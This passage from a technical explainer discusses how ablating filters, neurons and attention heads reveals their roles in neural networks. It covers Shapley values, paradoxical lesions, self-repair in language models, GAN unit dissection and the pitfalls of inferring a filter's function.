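| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C brings back the label in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each.

In general, let $N$ be the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ the network's score when only the filters in $S$ are working. The Shapley value of filter $i$ is

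$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is what filter $i$ adds to the filters in $S$. The denominator counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so every size gets equal weight. Filter A adds something only when $S$ contains C and not B. There are two sets of size one, so A's value is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, as in the table.

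Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact network's score and its score with everything frozen. A filter that never adds anything to the score gets zero, and two interchangeable filters get the same value. The values are also additive, meaning that a filter's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each. No other way of dividing the score has all these properties. Because of additivity, a filter's value for accuracy on a test set is the average of its values for the individual images, so the method can in principle be applied to a single prediction.

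The difficulty is the number of sets. Three filters have eight subsets, but 512 filters have about $10^{154}$. In practice, researchers draw random orders and average what each filter adds:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is a random order and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of filters before $i$ in that order. With 1,000 random orders, the estimate for filter A would typically be within about 0.012 of the true 1/6. Each order still requires running the network once per filter, which is slow in a large network.

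### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) made the method fast enough for Inception-v3, mostly by using two shortcuts. Inception-v3 is a convolutional network with 17,216 filters before its final layer. They held removed filters at their mean output and did not retrain the network.

They started each random order with the intact network, removed filters until accuracy fell below a threshold, and then treated every remaining filter's contribution as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to push Inception-v3 below the threshold, so they could skip roughly 90% of each order.

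They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. This strategy comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machines to keep trying. In a smaller network, it needed only 8.7% as many samples as plain random sampling. Even so, the calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Ghorbani and Zou computed the values on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested them on the other half. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

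They then looked for filters that mattered to a single class, after excluding the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of four classes, including zebra and dumbbell, removing the top 40 filters severely impaired recognition of that class but left overall accuracy intact. The Shapley ranking was better for identifying filters whose removal does damage than three simpler rankings, which used the size of a filter's weights, the size of its response, and the damage from removing it alone.

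The comparison with single removals is the most relevant here. It supports the idea that interactions matter, but may exaggerate the advantage. The class rankings used only 25 images per class, so each image accounts for four percentage points. Removing one filter will often change no labels, which leaves many filters tied. A ranking based on the class's score margin over the highest-scoring other class would have been a stronger baseline.

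Conductance, the gradient-based score of Dhamdhere and colleagues, also did worse than Shapley value. Reducing overall accuracy to chance required removing twice as many filters. For the "carousel" class, removing the top 20 filters by conductance lowered accuracy to 40%, compared with 8% for the top 20 by Shapley value.

A filter can also have a negative value, meaning it lowers the score on average. Ghorbani and Zou computed filter values for a network that classified faces by gender, using a photo collection balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women from 54.7% to 81.9% on held-out photographs, while accuracy on the network's original test images fell only a little. Because removing filters can usefully repair a network, ablation studies should measure improvements as well as damage.

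### A second lesion that restores the output

Removing a component can also undo the harm from removing another. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a clear case in a network small enough to examine completely. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had designed it to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It had learned the game to some degree, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

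The researchers first cut each neuron and connection, one at a time, and had the damaged network play thousands of games. Then they estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which involved about 70,000 different combinations of cuts.

Neuron 0 looked unimportant because removing it alone did almost nothing, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Cutting only the loop from the neuron back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, even though removing the whole neuron also removed that loop and the neuron's ten other connections.

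The wiring explains this. Neuron 0 stood for the action "do nothing". Input −4 excited it, and the loop suppressed it. The effects of different cuts were as follows:

| Connections cut | What neuron 0 did | Play |
|---|---|---|
| None | The loop kept it quiet | Normal |
| The loop | It became overactive, so the network kept choosing "do nothing" | Severely impaired |
| The input from −4 | It had too little input to take over | Normal |
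| Both | It had too little input to take over | Restored |

Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. They first described it in cats, where a second brain lesion partly reversed a vision problem caused by the first.

The loop was needed only to cancel the input from −4, and the network would have performed better without that input. Cutting the loop alone made the loop seem necessary for play, while cutting the input alone made the input seem almost irrelevant. The Shapley values reflected the relationship between them, with a large positive value for the loop and a negative one for the input.

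The explanation is convincing for the two connections, but it doesn't fully explain why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons. Removing the neuron always cuts the loop and the input together, which is harmless when the rest of the network is intact. Its high value must come from combinations in which other neurons are missing too, and Fakhar and Hilgetag don't identify those combinations.

The effect can occur without loops, which convolutional networks don't usually have. Suppose filter P lowers the cat's lead by 3, filter Q raises it by 3, and the lead without either is 2. Freezing Q gives a lead of −1 and changes the label to "dog". Freezing P as well brings the lead back to 2. If the score is 1 for "cat" and 0 for anything else, the Shapley values are −1/2 for P and +1/2 for Q. Measuring the lead instead of the label would make this case much easier to understand, because the two filters'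 effects on the lead add up.

Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested Shapley values on brain injuries from 581 stroke patients. They invented functions that depended on one or two brain regions, then checked whether different methods could find those regions. When either of two regions was enough, Shapley values classified 93% of regions correctly, compared with 39% and 47% for two methods that considered one region at a time. When performance instead declined gradually with damage to either region, their accuracy fell to 64%, still higher than both other methods. This is only modest support for using Shapley values on networks, because strokes often damage neighbouring regions together, which causes errors in the simpler methods, whereas someone freezing filters can choose exactly which ones to remove.

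### What Shapley values leave out

A Shapley value averages over so many combinations that it hides which of them mattered. The cat example requires C and at least one of A and B. Another network might require either C or both A and B. The values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 in both cases, but freezing the filters has different effects:

| Filters frozen | Network needs C and (A or B) | Network needs C or (A and B) |
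|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat |
| B | cat | cat |
| C | dog | cat |
| A and B | dog | cat |
| A and C | dog | dog |
| B and C | dog | dog |

C is necessary in the first network, but no single filter is necessary in the second. Shapley values alone can't distinguish the two networks. For a particular prediction, a list of the minimal sets of filters whose freezing changes the label is more informative. These sets are {C} and {A, B} for the first network, and {A, C} and {B, C} for the second.

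The values also do not describe what a filter computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag say this explicitly and treat the values as a guide to which parts deserve closer study. They found the "do nothing" mechanism by examining the activity of the neurons they had identified using the values.

Shapley values also depend heavily on damaged networks. In Inception-v3, almost all the measurable contributions came from networks with up to a tenth of their filters missing. Halfway through that range, about 860 filters are frozen, so the concern about activations that never occur in training is much more serious than for a single frozen filter. A filter might get a high value because it improves a badly damaged network that would never classify a real photograph. Ghorbani and Zou partly address this by removing their top filters from the otherwise intact network, where those filters did matter a great deal.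 This confirms that the filters matter as a group, but not that each filter's exact value is right.

### Self-repair in language models

In the cat example, B was already active and did not change when A was frozen. In language models, by contrast, later components often change their output after an ablation, which preserves much of the original prediction. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named one form of it after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They gave a seven-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Then they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so they could measure each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the predicted word before and after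 this ablation.

A later attention layer increased its contribution, and some other late layers, which normally lowered the predicted word's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating such a layer would make it look much less important than its direct contribution suggests.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for individual attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) on ordinary text. The repair was partial on average and varied enormously from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss. They identified two contributing mechanisms:

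- Erasure. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the earlier one removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3.
- Normalization. These models divide the running total by its own size. Removing a component usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

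Neither mechanism requires the model to detect damage. Rushing and Nanda concluded that much of the effect may be a by-product of pushing a model into unusual states, though they had first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. They also doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, extends the method of freezing B before A to search for backup components. It removes a known set of components, then ablates each remaining component in turn. The backups should be the components whose ablation effect grows most relative to their effect in the intact model.

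The test case was GPT-2-small's choice between "John" and "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name, and earlier researchers had identified eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

The method separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the intact model, ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603, and the best gradient-based ranking scored 0.665. To check whether any similar damage would reveal the same heads, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that changed the output about as much. The score then fell to 0.40. This control shows that the backups belong to the particular heads that were removed.

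They also tested whether the backups' response preserved the answer. After removing the main heads, they fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.57.

The results beyond this well-studied example are weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the scores agreed with a separate measure of repair more often than not, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. Users of the method must also supply the main components, and there is no obvious way to choose them if single ablations have missed them because of redundancy.

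### Repair as a counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most apparent backups are later components that already respond to the earlier component in the intact model, rather than switching on when it is ablated. In their account, ablation only changes the input to that response.

Researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons' activations between their values for the two statements in a pair, instead of deleting the neurons.

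If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of 1 keeps the neuron's natural activation, 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 gives it its activation on the partner statement. Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which takes it past its value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it.

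For each dose, they measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the lead of the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which contributes more as the earlier signal weakens. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 at the halfway point and 1.5 at a dose of −1. Its response to the earlier neuron is the same throughout, but someone who compared only the intact model with one ablation might think that a backup had switched on.

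Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights. The other 16 had positive slopes, so they passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, and a simpler explanation than active repair. But a gentle curve might have fitted nearly as well, and the linear fit failed at larger doses. Ahmad and colleagues also studied only one main task, and they chose components whose weights were connected with words such as "true" and "false". Their claim to have found the single explanation of self-repair goes beyond this evidence. In GPT-2-small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all of them counterweights, and the other three remain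 unexplained.

### What carries over to convolutional networks

The self-repair experiments used transformers, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to image filters. Some of the mechanisms could also occur in a convolutional network, but others mostly could not.

A network with ordinary batch normalization is unlikely to repair the effect of a frozen filter through normalization. Its stored averages stay the same after the freeze, so it doesn't enlarge the remaining activations to compensate. Networks that compute new averages for each input, like those in Tian's experiments, could repair themselves this way.

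A later filter can erase an earlier filter's effect by responding to it and pushing the output the other way. Shortcuts make this easy. Suppose a filter at the end of a ResNet block adds 2 to the cat logit through the shortcut, and a filter in a later block responds by subtracting 1.4. Freezing the earlier filter lowers the logit by only 0.6. Freezing it while holding the later filter at its feature map from the intact network would lower the logit by the full 2. Both numbers are correct, since 0.6 is the effect on the network as a whole and 2 is the filter's own contribution before the later filter responds.

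Residual image networks also seem to have many alternative routes. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the layers of these networks often don't depend on one another, and that the networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Removing one route would then leave many others working.

A dose experiment would be easy to adapt. It would use two photographs that differ only in whether a cat is present, and gradually move a filter's feature map from one version to the other. If later filters respond linearly, the apparent repair is probably an opposing effect that was already there before the intervention. If they stay flat and then change abruptly, a ReLU has probably switched on, as $h$ does in the cat example. For a sparse filter that outputs zero without the cat, freezing at zero is exactly a dose of −1. This is another reason zero is often a sensible replacement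 for such filters.

### Dropout during training

Dropout seems likely to be one cause of redundancy, because a network that loses random filters during training performs better if other filters can do the same job. There must be other causes too, since the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, which would have a similar effect.

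Dropout makes convolutional networks less sensitive to freezing. Ghorbani and Zou trained two versions of SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, to classify faces by gender. In one version, each filter had a 50% chance of being switched off at every training step. This version was less accurate (95.0% versus 98.0%), but its filters' Shapley values were closer to zero, and it kept working after losing almost half of them, starting with the least valuable.

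In a network trained with dropout, a small effect from freezing one filter is therefore weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, because training has made other filters more likely to compensate for its loss. Freezing groups of filters is more informative in such a network, and it also departs less from training conditions than usual, since dropout has already removed many random combinations of filters. Even so, the remaining filters in this SqueezeNet could not compensate for removing the 30 most valuable of its 2,976 filters, which ruined its performance.

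## From a changed output to a claim about what a filter does

Suppose a network labels a photograph "ski resort", and the label changes when someone freezes a filter that usually activates on snow. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognised the ski resort by its snow. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Freezing the filter altered only that filter's contribution.
2. The output changed.
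3. So the prediction depended on the filter, compared with the value that replaced its activations.
4. The filter responds to snow.
5. So the prediction depended on snow.

### Whether the prediction depended on the filter

Freezing a filter also inserts a replacement value, which may do damage of its own. This is the main objection to the claim that freezing altered only the filter's contribution. If the effect persists with several replacement values and is larger than the effect of shuffled changes of the same size, the inserted value probably isn't responsible.

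A changed label is weak evidence of what a filter does if the image was already close to a decision boundary. Such cases are easy to spot by measuring how far the top class's score was above the next-highest before the filter was frozen.

If freezing a filter changes the output, then almost by definition the prediction depended on that filter. Dependence comes in degrees, and freezing nearly any active filter will shift the lead slightly, so the useful result is how large the shift is compared with the shifts from freezing other filters. An unchanged output wouldn't prove that the prediction didn't depend on the filter, because backup filters can compensate for the frozen one.

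### What the filter responds to

Researchers often decide what a filter responds to by looking at the images that activate it most, but those images can be misleading. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to describe 512 units in a network that generates pictures of living rooms. For 201 of the units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. People called one unit "sofa" after seeing the 20 images that activated it most, but in a sample of 1,000 images it was often active on ceilings.

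The best remedy is to test the description on images that weren't used to choose it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) automates such a test for features that a second network extracted from image models. A language model reads captions of patches from five images that strongly activate a feature and proposes a description of what the active patches have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

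### From the filter to the snow

The prediction can depend on a filter that responds to snow without depending on the snow itself. Suppose the filter also responds to white sand, and the photograph has sand at the top and snow at the bottom. If later layers use only the top of the filter's map, freezing the whole map could change the label, but editing the snow out of the photograph would not.

*What the hell is a representation anyway*, an online essay, separates the content of a representation, such as snow, from its vehicle, the part of the network that carries that content. Freezing a filter tests the vehicle. The best evidence for a conclusion about the content is that the damage often falls where the filter's label suggests, as when freezing the bed filter hurt classification of "bedroom". This evidence comes from comparing the damage across many classes with what activates the filter,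 so one changed prediction can't supply it.

One could change the image and the filter separately by taking one photograph with snow and a copy with the snow edited out, then running each with the filter's map from either version. The numbers below are invented.

| Photograph | Filter's map taken from | Lead of "ski resort" |
|---|---|---|
| With snow | Photograph with snow | 3 |
| Snow edited out | Photograph without snow | 0.5 |
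| With snow | Photograph without snow | 1 |
| Snow edited out | Photograph with snow | 2.5 |

Editing out the snow lowers the lead by 2.5. Changing only the filter's map lowers it by 2, and restoring the map in the edited photograph raises it by 2. So most of the snow's effect passes through this filter. If the third row had stayed near 3, the prediction would still have depended on snow, but mostly through other filters. Editing may leave visible traces, so a similar-sized edit to something else in the picture would be a useful control.

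When Levin and colleagues covered the seal in the shark photograph, they did only the half of this experiment that changes the image.

A filter's activity is also weak evidence of how much it contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared neurons' activity with their contributions in a recurrent network of 36 neurons that predicted a chaotic series of numbers. They measured each neuron's contribution at every time step by averaging over many combinations of removed neurons, as with Shapley values. One neuron's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Some neurons' contributions rose and fell with their activity, while others' moved in the opposite direction.

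Part of this is unsurprising, because a small activation multiplied by a large outgoing weight can have a large effect. The network was also tiny and not convolutional, but a convolutional filter's activations can likewise be small while their effect on the output is large.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They disabled 3,510 of its transistors, one at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

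| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game. The transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers. Perhaps only one of the three games tested needs a particular operation to start, but a fourth game might need it as well.

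Starting Donkey Kong did depend on those transistors, but that dependence doesn't show what a transistor is for. Looking at the transistors' activity wouldn't have shown it either. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting that brightness. Someone who found that disabling one of these stopped a game might wrongly conclude that the game depended on detecting brightness.

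The experiment also depended on a replacement value. Jonas and Kording describe removing transistors, but they forced each one to stay on. Forcing them off might have stopped different games. They also counted a game as working if it drew its first frame, which is a narrow test of what a processor does.

Specialisation is more plausible for a trained filter than for a transistor. The processor came out in 1975, before any of these games existed, so its designers can't have made a transistor for Donkey Kong, but training adjusts every filter according to its effect on a particular set of classes. A filter can also detect a complicated pattern, because it combines thousands of inputs from earlier layers, whereas a transistor is a switch with three terminals.

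Early filters are closer to transistors. If freezing an edge filter hurts predictions of "zebra" the most, the filter still detects edges, and many other classes use it. Even late filters, such as those for snow and trees, often serve many classes. Which class suffers most depends partly on which classes are tested, just as the list of transistors that only Donkey Kong depends on would change with the other games Jonas and Kording tried.

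"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that disabling transistors would be more informative if researchers could control exactly which code the processor was running. Controlling the input is fairly easy for image networks, because an experimenter can choose pictures that differ in a single feature.

### Trees and doors in an image generator

The best evidence that units have recognisable functions comes from networks that make pictures. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to turn random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real photographs. In the same 2020 paper as their ski resort experiment, Bau and colleagues tested a GAN trained on photographs of churches.

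Researchers ranked the 512 units in one layer by how well their activity overlapped with trees in the finished picture, then set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 randomly generated pictures, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Buildings stayed in place, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

They also chose 20 door units and raised them, at selected positions, to a level that each normally exceeds only 1% of the time. This level is high but occurs naturally, unlike activations multiplied by 50. Doors appeared in buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. It was almost impossible to add a door to a tree or the sky.

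This evidence is stronger than a changed label because the feature itself appears in the output. In a classifier, snow is in the input and the output is only a set of class scores, so someone has to infer that snow was the reason. In the generator, researchers can count the tree pixels before and after. They can also test both directions, as Bau and colleagues had done in their 2018 paper with a measure called the average causal effect:

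$$\delta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\bigr]$$

Here $x_{\text{on}}$ is the picture with the chosen units forced on, $x_{\text{off}}$ is the picture with them set to zero, and $s_c$ records where a segmentation model finds object $c$. The averages run over pictures and positions. Reporting the two terms separately is also useful, because $\delta$ could be large when forcing the units on adds many trees, even if setting the units to zero has no effect.

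Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so the units were not solely responsible for their objects. In a GAN that made kitchens, one unit's activity predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, but the network often drew windows without activating that unit. In the 2018 experiments, removing 20 units could erase most people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential to the scene.

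The door experiment also shows how much a unit's effect depends on the rest of the network. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) followed the same change through the later layers and found a larger effect on buildings than near trees or sky. The units therefore lead to a door only where the surroundings allow one. How the later layers suppress an unsuitable door remained unexplained.

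### Filters and directions

A filter may not be the right component to freeze. If $a$ is the list of all the filters' activations at one position, and $r$ is a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, then

$$\hat{a} = a - (r \cdot a)\,r$$

removes the direction $r$ from the activations. If $r$ has a 1 for one filter and 0 for the rest, this sets that filter to zero. Any other $r$ removes a combination of filters.

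Zhou and colleagues tested whether removing single filters affects accuracy more than removing random directions in a layer's activations. To remove a random direction, they applied a random rotation to the activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated back. Without the zeroing step, the rotations cancel and accuracy stays the same. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last group of layers in an 18-layer ResNet, removing single filters reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing random directions did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

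Random directions are a good control in one respect, because a rotation preserves the total squared activation and so they carry as much activity as the filters on average. But the test is easy to pass, because a random direction contains only a little of each of the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If only the bed filter were active, removing a random direction would remove about 1/256 of its activity on average. The result supports the claim that filters are better than random directions, but some other set of directions might be better still.

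There is a good reason to expect this. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) contrasts local coding, in which one neuron stands for one concept, with distributed coding, in which a concept is a pattern over several neurons. Four filters could represent six features if each feature activated a different pair:

- fur activates filters 1 and 2;
- snow activates filters 1 and 3;
- wheels activate filters 3 and 4;
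- three other features use the remaining pairs.

Researchers call this superposition, meaning that a network represents more features than it has neurons or filters. It works only if few features occur together. Fur and wheels in the same place would activate all four filters, and so would snow and the feature that uses filters 2 and 4.

Freezing filter 1 in this network halves the signals for fur and snow and leaves the signal for wheels unchanged. This is a fact about filter 1, but the filter does not represent a single feature. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) warn in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that such mixtures of features can undermine explanations of individual neurons.

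Removing the direction for fur also has side effects. It turns the fur pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) into zeros, as intended, but it changes the snow pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0). This weakens the snow signal and gives filter 2 a negative activation, which a ReLU can't output.

The most popular way to find such directions is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a large set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 50 random neurons in a language model with 50 random features found this way. The neurons were much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. But for image models, Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of these features' interpretability did not correlate with one another or with the team's own score. So it is hard to tell when a set of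 directions has solved the problem.

Experiments that remove directions have had mixed results. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that removing one direction from a single layer of a language model eliminated other classes along with the target and badly damaged the model's predictions of text. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) describes a model that classifies images from examples in its prompt. With two to five examples per class, removing the top 15 directions affected accuracy more than removing all 128 in the set. Removing only the other 113 improved accuracy a little, so they seemed to counteract the top 15 slightly. Directions can therefore mask one another's effects, as filters can.

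Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, changed the network to make better components available. They trained a convolutional network to guide a mouse through a maze to some cheese. In place of a ReLU, each channel multiplied the outputs of two filters, $u$ and $v$. For a patch of input $x$,

$$(u \cdot x)(v \cdot x) = \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl((u+v)\cdot x\bigr)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\bigl((u-v)\cdot x\bigr)^2$$

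The channel's output is the squared response of one combined filter minus that of another. When $u$ and $v$ have the same length, the two combined filters point along what Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. When they kept only the top two eigenfilters for each channel throughout the network, the mouse solved mazes as well as before. With only one per channel, it still reached the cheese but made some wrong moves.

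The recovery with two eigenfilters was guaranteed, because the formula has only two terms and nothing important had been removed. Oozeer and colleagues conclude that examining single channels is uninformative. The final layer gave a more interesting result. Each action had many eigenvectors there, and keeping only the largest one for each action preserved a success rate of nearly 100%.

Researchers can also look for patterns across filters and still freeze whole filters. Melander and colleagues found groups of channels without using class labels, and these groups matched the ImageNet classes better than individual channels did. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely related to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

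For a ReLU network, single filters are still a sensible place to start. The ReLU acts on each filter separately, which favors learning useful features in single filters, and the rotation experiment suggests that this often happens. If the images that activate a filter most strongly have nothing obvious in common, or freezing it slightly worsens predictions for many unrelated classes, it makes more sense to test groups of filters or directions next.

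### Predicting failures in advance

A claim about a filter's function becomes much more convincing if it predicts results nobody has seen yet. Zhou and colleagues predicted which class would be harmed most by freezing a filter in new networks. The filter's overlap scores with visual concepts, such as beds, predicted this about as well as its class selectivity did.

The same approach could test a single filter more severely. If the bed filter's function is to detect beds, then freezing it should:

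- lower the lead of "bedroom" when a bed is visible, but not when the bed is out of the frame;
- also hurt scenes such as hospital rooms, even if nobody used them to choose the label "bed";
- cancel most of the effect of pasting a bed into a picture of an empty room.

The filter might instead detect white fabric, not bedding. Pictures of dark bedding and white curtains would distinguish the two explanations, provided the experimenter wrote down the predictions from each before freezing any filters.

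Bau and colleagues came close to this in 2018. They looked at the images that most strongly activated each of 512 units in a GAN and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose images had obvious flaws. Removing those units improved the pictures, as expected if the units caused the flaws. A standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better) fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% after random removals.

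The random units were an imperfect control. The researchers tested pictures in which the flawed units were especially active, so removing random units probably changed those pictures less. But disturbing a network usually makes its output worse, so disturbance alone can't easily explain a large improvement.

"Function" can mean a component's effect or the reason it is there. These 20 units make flaws in those pictures, but nobody would say that is what they are for. The second meaning does make some sense for a trained filter, because training may have kept a pattern of weights for the errors it prevented. Freezing the finished filter reveals only its effects, so establishing why it is there would take evidence from training, such as whether the filter still develops when the training images contain no beds.

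Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems with known answers before trusting them on the brain. Filter freezing could be tested the same way, on a network trained with pictures in which shape determines the class and colour varies at random. Some filters might still respond to red squares, and freezing those filters might change predictions. Repainting the squares would then show whether the colour mattered or only the shape.
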